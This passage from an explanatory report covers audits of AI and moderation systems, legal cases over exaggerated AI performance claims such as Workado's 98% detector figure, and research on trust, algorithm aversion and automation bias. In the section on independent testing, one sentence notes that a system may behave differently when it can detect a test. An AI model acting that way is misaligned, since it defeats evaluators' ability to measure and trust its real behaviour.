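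Auditors did find errors when they checked published figures against internal data. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its records and got different numbers from those in its transparency report. YouTube's auditor found that 14% of the platform's records of moderation decisions missed its four-day target for reaching the EU's public database. LinkedIn's auditor could not reach a conclusion about its transparency report because the company had not documented how it produced the numbers.

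A platform's report can match its internal records perfectly even if its moderation was inaccurate. If the records show that the platform reversed 4% of its removals, an auditor can confirm that the report gives the same figure. Testing accuracy would require people to judge a sample of posts again.

The EU's rules let auditors decide whether to do this. They require reports to be free of "material error or omission", but don't define a material error or prescribe a method for finding one. Platforms can also set their own benchmarks, as YouTube did with its four-day target, so two auditors could give different opinions on the same performance.

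X's first audit shows how uneven audits can be. The consulting firm FTI failed X for leaving the error rates of its automated systems out of its transparency report. It also noted that X declined a live discussion of its moderators' qualifications and language skills. But FTI passed X on its duty to send decisions to the public database, even though X's report listed 19,828 automated actions and the database had no X records marked as automated. FTI seems to have checked that X submitted records, but not whether they matched its report.

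According to KPMG, second-round auditors found that some platforms still published no accuracy or error rates for automated moderation, or did not break them down by language. Platforms released precision and recall figures in early 2026, too late for that round. Auditors could check them in the 2026 round, and Snapchat's inconsistent figures would be an easy place to start. Some of the 2026 reports have yet to appear. Scott and Jahangir point out that these documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

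### Payment, scope and access

Under both schemes, the auditor works for the company it examines, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The DSA audits suggest that this pressure has limits, because 19 of the 23 overall opinions in 2025 were negative. FTI also rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites, and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks across its site.

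Who pays for an audit may affect what the auditor examines more than what the auditor concludes. For example, the firm that ShotSpotter's maker paid to audit the system checked only the company's own records. New York's law sets the scope of the audits it requires, so they are narrow no matter who pays for them.

Independent testers can choose their own questions, but a vendor can refuse them access or use contract terms to prevent a test. Terms of service often forbid automated queries, fake accounts or reverse engineering, and some software licenses forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. A system may also behave differently when it can detect a test.

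### A proposal for the leading AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that combine independence with access. Independent experts would see confidential information at the companies that build the most advanced AI, and publish conclusions about those companies' safety and security claims. At present, a company that gives outsiders such access usually does so under a private contract, and can strongly influence when they test, what they test and what they publish.

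The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for every company whose models are no more than a year behind the leaders. It recommends that the most advanced companies move to Level 2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole company as well as its products. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

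Readers of an audit report would therefore know how much its conclusions depended on trusting the company, which the DSA's grades do not show. The auditor would also define the metrics instead of accepting the company's. The report would list the conditions under which each finding holds, and a finding would lapse when its conditions changed, for example after a major model update. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary.

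Such audits would be expensive, because auditors would need specialists in AI, security and corporate governance, and would have to interview staff, inspect records and return after major releases. The largest developers could afford this more easily than a small company a few months behind them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few auditors, and that increasing their number quickly could lower their quality. They suggest automating parts of the work, and encouraging demand through insurance and government purchasing rules. They also note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers.

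Auditors' independence is harder to secure. Several of the proposal's authors work for organizations that test AI systems or insure against their failures and could gain business from it, which is a reason to look closely at its safeguards. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

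Under these safeguards a company could still choose and pay its own auditor, and the proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. One option would be to charge developers a levy and have the supervisory body assign the auditors. Companies could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business, but a developer that expected a bad result would have good reason to stay out unless the law required it to take part.

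## What the law requires of performance claims

Laws that require audits cover only a few kinds of AI system, but advertising law applies to almost any company that publishes a performance figure. In the United States, an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the requirement.

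### Evidence before the advertisement

The rule that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for their claims comes from a 1972 FTC decision about the drug company Pfizer. According to the law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the FTC warned that a claim without one would break the law even if it was true and the product worked as advertised. A vendor that advertises its AI system as "98% accurate" based on a guess has therefore broken the law even if the guess is right. The FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation explains that a factual claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none.

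An advertiser that says "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. For other claims, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. An advertiser that lacked the required evidence when the advertisement appeared has broken the law even if it gathers the evidence later, but the FTC may drop a case if the later evidence proves the claim true.

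In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that to show a claim is deceptive, it must establish that the claim is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and that it is material, meaning that it could affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. It presumes that explicit claims are material, because a company is unlikely to advertise something buyers don't care about. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that nobody takes seriously.

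The FTC can challenge a performance claim by showing that it is false or that the company had no adequate basis for it. The second is often much easier for AI products, because the FTC needs only the company's files and does not have to build a test set or run the software.

An FTC complaint contains unproven allegations. Companies often settle by accepting an order without admitting the allegations, so no judge decides whether they are true. Only a judgment, or an agency's decision after a contested hearing, determines that.

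### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a detector meant to tell AI-written text from human writing. Anyone could try it for free from November 2022, and for about a year from September 2023 unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised the detector as 98% or 98.3% accurate and claimed that it worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that its training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

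The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado traces the software to a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT, with no blog posts and no text from other AI systems. Workado had not tested the model on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' published results for academic text. The figure may therefore have been correct for abstracts, but the FTC objected to Workado's using it for other kinds of writing, which differed from the training data (distribution shift).

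The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. An FTC press release called this recall figure the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) repeated the mistake.

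The difference matters to anyone whose writing goes through the detector. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, because 53.2% on AI-written texts and 95.8% on human texts average to 74.5%. It therefore missed nearly half of the AI-written texts but wrongly flagged only about one human text in 24. A detector that was 53% accurate on both kinds of text would have wrongly flagged almost half of the human texts. Both figures are still far too low to support Workado's claim.

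The complaint alleges that the claim was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated", so the FTC did not have to choose between the two. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegation, and the FTC issued the final order in August 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* does not require Workado to pay anything, but it does require the company to email its subscribers about the case. It also bars Workado for 20 years from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has reliable evidence for them.

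The order also requires Workado to keep records of any test it relies on, including the test data and its mix of cases, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and the reasons the test data suits the product's expected use. A company that had kept such records for the 98.3% figure would have noticed that its only test data was academic.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC refused because it thought the duty to hold evidence was enough. The FTC's earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a further requirement that Workado post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one.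 Unlike the FTC, customers can't demand Workado's test records.

### Five other cases

Other American cases concern quite different claims, and they reached different legal stages.

| Company | Claim | Legal stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its service works like a human lawyer | Settlement with the FTC, final in January 2025 | $193,000 and a notice to subscribers |
| Evolv | Its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items; an independent body tested them | Settlement with the FTC, entered by a court in December 2024 | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
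| Pieces Technologies | Its software makes fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | Settlement with Texas, September 2024 | Explain its metrics or have an auditor check them |
| Tesla | The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | State agency's decision after a hearing, December 2025 | Stop using "Autopilot" in California marketing or lose the right to sell cars there for 30 days |
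| Nate | AI completes customers' purchases | Criminal charges against its founder, April 2025 | Prison if convicted |

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *Complaint* challenges this claim as untested, alleging that the company never tested whether the service worked like a lawyer and employed no attorneys who could have checked. The FTC also alleged that some claims were false, including that the software could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. A favorable quotation that DoNotPay credited to the Los Angeles Times came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers. The final order, which the FTC (2025) announced after a unanimous vote, bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that it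 does. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The FTC's case against Evolv relied on failures in use. It cited a school where the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After staff turned up the sensitivity, the scanners' false positive rate reached 50%. A second charge concerned a report that Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party", a center for safety at sports events. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv helped the center design the test and worked with it to remove negative results from the report.

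Evolv did not admit or pay anything. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) shows that few customers benefited. Only schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel, and the order excluded those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or ordered more after using the first ones for some time. Presumably the FTC thought that those schools had had a chance to judge the scanners.

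Evolv said the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only past marketing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The FTC did not try to take the scanners off the market, but its allegation that they missed guns and knives at average settings was about efficacy.

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the figures were "likely inaccurate". The attorney general did not publish a competing rate. Pieces denies wrongdoing and maintains that its figure is right. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's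 *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement includes none. Pieces must explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the state can end it after one year.

The settlement does not establish whether the advertised rate was right. Such a low rate is hard to check, as with AI scribes' notes. If the rate is per summary, confirming it would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. A rule that requires the advertiser to produce the evidence is most useful when a claim is this hard to check.

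Of the six cases, only Tesla's was decided after both sides had argued it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of using two names that implied its cars could drive themselves. Tesla's website had also promised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". No accuracy test was necessary, because the cars could not operate without a driver's supervision. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the names belonged to an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

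The judge proposed to suspend Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the department accepted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to fix the problem first. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it then dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that there would be no suspension.

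Tesla objected that "not one single customer came forward" to complain, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). It also argued that the DMV had known about the names for years. The first objection would fail under the FTC's standard, which requires only that a claim be likely to mislead, but the DMV acted under California law. In February 2026 Tesla sued to overturn the decision, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were misled (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*).

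The most serious accusations are against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, whose shopping app was supposed to use AI to fill in the checkout forms on any store's website. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud for misleading investors, who had put in more than $40 million. According to the indictment, the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and contract workers in the Philippines completed them by hand. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. To convict, a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt that Saniger meant to deceive, whereas the FTC does not need to prove intent. The evidence may be simpler than in a dispute over accuracy, though, because a company's own records can show whether a person or a program placed an order.

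### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring such cases under President Trump. It started more than a dozen in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026). Many concerned claims made to other businesses, which matters because AI buyers are often hospitals, schools or companies. The FTC has also charged suppliers that gave resellers deceptive marketing material.

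The FTC has given up a broader theory of liability. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its users the means to produce fake customer reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering a review-writing service. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to revisit orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and it set the Rytr order aside that December. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains the FTC's new view that a tool is not unlawful merely because somebody could use it to deceive. This view is compatible with the cases against suppliers of marketing material, since that material was itself deceptive. It also leaves the rule on substantiation unchanged, and the FTC made the Workado order final a month after the plan appeared.

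In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect answers that are as accurate and objective as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its users. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the FTC would apply this even to changes a company makes to comply with state law. The FTC's example is a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable when customers' use of their systems leads to discrimination. The FTC suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such conduct. Companies could protect themselves with a prominent disclosure.

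Under the proposal, ordinary mistakes by an AI system would generally not count as deception, but understating their likelihood still could. The proposal would therefore not protect a vendor that advertised a false hallucination rate.

There are good reasons to doubt the proposal's central idea that changing a system to avoid discrimination makes it less accurate. Whether it does depends on what the system's outputs are compared with. If software for screening job applicants learned from the past choices of managers who had overlooked good female applicants, correcting for this would make it agree less with those choices but could make it better at predicting who does the job well. The FTC would also need to show what users expect. Under its own 1983 letter, implied claims sometimes require outside evidence, such as a survey. And a policy statement does not bind the courts, which would have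 to decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's. The FTC accepted comments until July 31.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's closest counterpart is its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under it, courts and regulators can order a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or too weak. The trader therefore has to produce evidence only when an authority asks for it, while in the United States a company breaks the law as soon as it advertises without evidence. The directive protects consumers, and a separate directive on misleading advertising gives authorities similar powers when the buyer is a business.

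The EU's AI Act will require makers of systems it classes as high-risk to state the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. This duty does not apply yet.

Britain's advertising code resembles the American rule. It requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before they publish it. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's own regulator, can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't impose fines. But since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court.

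### How far such cases deter

Companies that were caught have paid little directly. Workado, Evolv and Pieces paid nothing, and DoNotPay paid $193,000, which equals about 900 one-year subscriptions at the price in the complaint. One reason is that in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the provision the FTC had long used to recover money in federal court allows only orders about present and future conduct. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, thought that even the right to cancel in the Evolv settlement was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority, and Holyoak (2024), another commissioner, opposed it.

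DiResta lists larger judgments of $18 million against Air AI, which sold business opportunities based on conversational AI, and $15.7 million against FBA Machine, which promised income from online stores run with AI. The FTC suspended part of the second judgment because the defendants could not pay. Both cases were mainly about promises of earnings, where customers' losses are easy to see. A school or hospital that bought software with an exaggerated accuracy figure may never find out how much it lost as a result.

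Other consequences of a settlement could also deter a company. Breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and Workado's order lasts 20 years. Customers learn of the case from an email the company sends them. Fleischaker also points to shareholders, who have filed several class actions over AI claims, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. The charges against Saniger probably alarm executives more than any FTC order does. But Saniger is accused of lying about whether the AI worked at all, and a vendor that quotes a real figure from an unsuitable test has little reason to fear prison.

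Nearly all these cases ended in settlements, so they also give other companies little guidance. None of the six produced a ruling on how much testing a figure such as 98% requires. The list of records in the Workado order is a useful guide to what the FTC expects, but it binds only Workado. The National Advertising Division, an advertising industry body, publishes more detailed decisions, but they have no legal force. It has found problems with productivity claims that rest on users' impressions, which METR's trial with programmers showed can be badly wrong.

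The number of cases doesn't show how many false claims companies withdrew or never made because they feared enforcement. Enforcement may make some companies vaguer instead of more honest, since a precise percentage is easier to challenge than "highly accurate". Workado had to stop advertising its figure but could keep selling the detector. A buyer with enough bargaining power can get more protection by writing the figure, the metric and the test into the contract. New York did this with ShotSpotter, but chose a formula in which false alerts raised the score.

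## What known failures do to people's trust

The cases against false performance claims have cost most vendors little, so the consequences of a failure depend largely on how customers and users react. Some stop relying on the system, and some also lose faith in other systems that work. Others keep relying on it, often because they never learn of the errors.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

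*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior such as accepting a system's advice. For example, a police officer can distrust a plate reader and still act on its alerts because nothing else monitors the road. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and refers to how well it does the task.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants, and no more or less. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for studying calibration, expresses it as a gap:

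Δ = *H* − *M*,

where *H* is a person's trust in the system and *M* is the system's estimated trustworthiness. A gap above a chosen threshold is over-trust, and an equally large negative gap is under-trust. A buyer who expected 95% of a plate reader's alerts to be right, when only 29% were, would have a gap of 0.66.

Attitudes are hard to measure on the same scale as accuracy, so many experiments measure people's decisions instead. The person answers alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be measured in cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice.

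Suppose a clerk judges whether 100 insurance claims are genuine. The clerk alone is right on 70 and the software on 80. Both are right on 58, both are wrong on 8, and they disagree on the other 34:

| | Cases | Clerk switches | Clerk doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right, clerk wrong | 22 | 11 (errors corrected) | 11 (under-reliance) |
| Clerk right, software wrong | 12 | 3 (over-reliance) | 9 (errors avoided) |

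*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of the software's useful corrections that the clerk accepted, here 11 / 22, or 50%. Relative self-reliance is the share of the software's bad advice that the clerk resisted, here 9 / 12, or 75%. The clerk finishes with 58 + 11 + 9 = 78 right answers. That is more than the clerk would get alone, slightly fewer than the software would get, and well short of the 92 possible with perfect judgment about when to switch.

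A simpler measure is the share of disagreements in which the clerk switched, which is 14 / 34, or 41%. A second clerk who accepted 2 of the 22 good suggestions and all 12 bad ones would also score 41%, but would finish with only 60 right answers. So an experiment that reports only how often people followed a system can't show whether they were right to follow it.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

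People may abandon a system after seeing it err, even if it makes smaller errors than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how real applicants had later ranked among their classmates. Before the main task, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants.

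In two later studies, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. In another, people had to choose between the model and a different participant. The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in the airline task.

The table compares people who had seen both sets of forecasts with people who had not seen the model's. The percentage points are estimated from the published test statistics, assuming that about half of the participants chose the model overall.

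| Study | Choice | Drop in the share choosing the model | Drop among those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model or self, admissions | 41 points | 33 points |
| 3a | Model or self, airlines | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| 3b | Larger repeat of 3a | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 | Model or another person, admissions | 24 points | 17 points |

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first study, its forecasts were close enough to earn the bonus only 18% of the time. Average confidence in it was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. But preferring human forecasts was a mistake, because they would have earned the bonus only 14% of the time. Seeing their own poor results did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

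People are not always averse to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Other researchers found that people trusted predictions about popular songs and romantic matches more when they thought the predictions came from an algorithm. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied human advisers who worked alone or with an AI assistant. When errors occurred, people lost trust mainly in the human adviser. This need not contradict the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found earlier, because their participants saw the algorithm itself make the mistakes.

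### When results fall short of the claim

Participants in those studies never heard an accuracy figure for the model. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both the figure people heard and the results they saw. Their participants guessed whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

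In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions from the model. Some were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others were given no figure. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After 20 predictions, a screen showed them that the model had been right 80% of the time. From then on, the stated figure explained only 1.4% of the variation. Paying people for correct answers made no significant difference.

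Another experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the gap between claimed and observed performance. The researchers told participants that a model was 50% or 90% accurate, then showed them results in which it was 55%, 80% or 100% accurate, so the largest shortfall was 35 percentage points. Everyone got the same predictions afterwards. People followed the model less when they had seen worse results, whatever the claim had been. But among people who had seen the same results, those who had been told 90% still followed the model more than those who had been told 50%.

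In this setting, an exaggerated claim still increased reliance after people had seen the model fall far short of it. This effect is less certain than the effect of the model's observed accuracy. In a separate experiment where the observed accuracy was also 55%, claims of 60% and 90% led to no significant difference in reliance once people had seen the model's results. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people generally trusted the model more after learning that it was more accurate than they were, except when it had fallen far below its stated accuracy. This is weak evidence that people may trust a model less because it fell short of a claim.

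Real customers are seldom told whether the AI was right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in Britain judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions without learning the correct diagnoses. Their trust did not become better calibrated with experience. The study also tested five ways of introducing the system. Only one reliably helped, and only with judgments of individual cases. It showed people that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's answer.

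*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand an AI system's stated accuracy, but did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy each generally have a larger effect on people's willingness to follow it than the confidence it reports for each prediction.

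### From one government algorithm to another

A failure can also affect how people see systems that had no part in it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

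On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The difference was almost the same in similar studies with a nationally representative sample (0.35) and with people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34).

Longoni and colleagues attribute this difference to people's belief that algorithms are more alike than humans are. The difference disappeared when they told participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the difference.

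These studies show that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They don't show how far trust in the second algorithm fell, because every group read about a failure. The effect remained in later studies that gave everyone the same error rate for benefit calculations, 35% to 40%, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because people already expected more mistakes from algorithms.

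Generalizing from one failure can also be sensible. Hundreds of hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model, so a poor result in Michigan was relevant to all of them. It was much less relevant to another company's software for reading mammograms.

Distrust of this kind could make people give up help they are entitled to. In a nationally representative sample, participants who read about an algorithm's failure were less willing than those who read about a person's to apply for disability benefits that an algorithm in their own state would calculate. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, and 0.55 among parents asked about financial assistance for families. Both figures are for stated intentions, and people in real need might apply anyway.

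### Following wrong advice

The opposite problem is automation bias, in which people accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. They may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

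| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and a tool that was wrong this often would be a poor one.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the advice moved an expert's estimate across the 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, so on this measure the experts did slightly worse with the advice than without it. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 / 560). That denominator includes all the cases in which the advice was right, so when the advice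 was wrong, it must have misled the experts more than 7% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how well such findings carry over to ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. But the radiologists showed severe bias even though reading mammograms is part of their job.

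People still accept mistakes from recent AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians followed a state-of-the-art language model even when it was wrong.

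*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI. It also reports that correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as probable. That figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can't increase tenfold if more than a tenth of the decisions were right without help.

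*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

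Training might help people decide when to accept advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, but they may have differed from the public before their training began.

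Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a product may therefore make users less alert to its remaining errors.

People can show either algorithm aversion or automation bias, depending on whether they learn of a system's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants after each forecast how far off the model had been. Experiments on automation bias usually leave people to notice mistakes for themselves, as most users must in practice.

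### Removals by software and by people

Social media users usually judge a moderation system by its decisions about posts they wrote or saw. People often say they are less satisfied with a decision once they learn that an algorithm made it, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Experiments on moderation have had more mixed results.

In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) told 676 people that an AI, a person or both had checked posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On average, people trusted the AI as much as the human moderators. They trusted the AI more if they thought of machines as objective, and less if they doubted that machines can make subjective judgments. Letting people give feedback to the algorithm increased trust. Dietvorst and colleagues had found a similar effect when they let people adjust a forecast.

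In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022), people used a simulated social network for two days. They trusted a moderation decision less when it appeared to come from an AI than when it appeared to come from other users, especially if the comment was ambiguous, but they did not consider the AI's decisions less fair. The two experiments compared AI with different kinds of people, which may explain part of the conflict between their results.

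People may judge a content moderation decision more by whether they agree with it than by who made it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed moderation decisions to American Facebook users and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. The users saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the outcome had a larger effect. A platform could therefore gain trust by making popular decisions, even if those decisions did not follow its rules.

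Explaining moderation decisions seems to help. A survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed found that 37% did not understand why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds of a user's later posts being removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. But the analysis of posts was not an experiment, and communities that explain removals may differ in other ways.

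The evidence for appeals is weaker. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* and found that none made people consider an automated decision fairer or more trustworthy than they did with no appeal. Some participants used their appeals to object to automation itself or to inconsistent enforcement, problems that a second review of one decision would not fix.

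None of these experiments varied a published error rate. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that publishing one would affect people's trust most before they had experience of the system. Users would still learn little from it about their own posts, because the error rate for some kinds of post can be much higher than the overall rate.

### What people do outside experiments

Police have sometimes relied far too much on software. By January 2025, American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after face recognition software picked them out. The Institute for Justice's 27 cases include drivers whom officers stopped because of a misread plate that nobody had compared with the car. Neither count shows how often officers fail to check, because nobody recorded the correct stops or the alerts that officers rightly ignored. Los Angeles officers recorded no action for most of the plates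 that set off alerts, so they don't simply obey the system. Roseville's police rules require a check before every stop, whether or not the officer trusts the camera.

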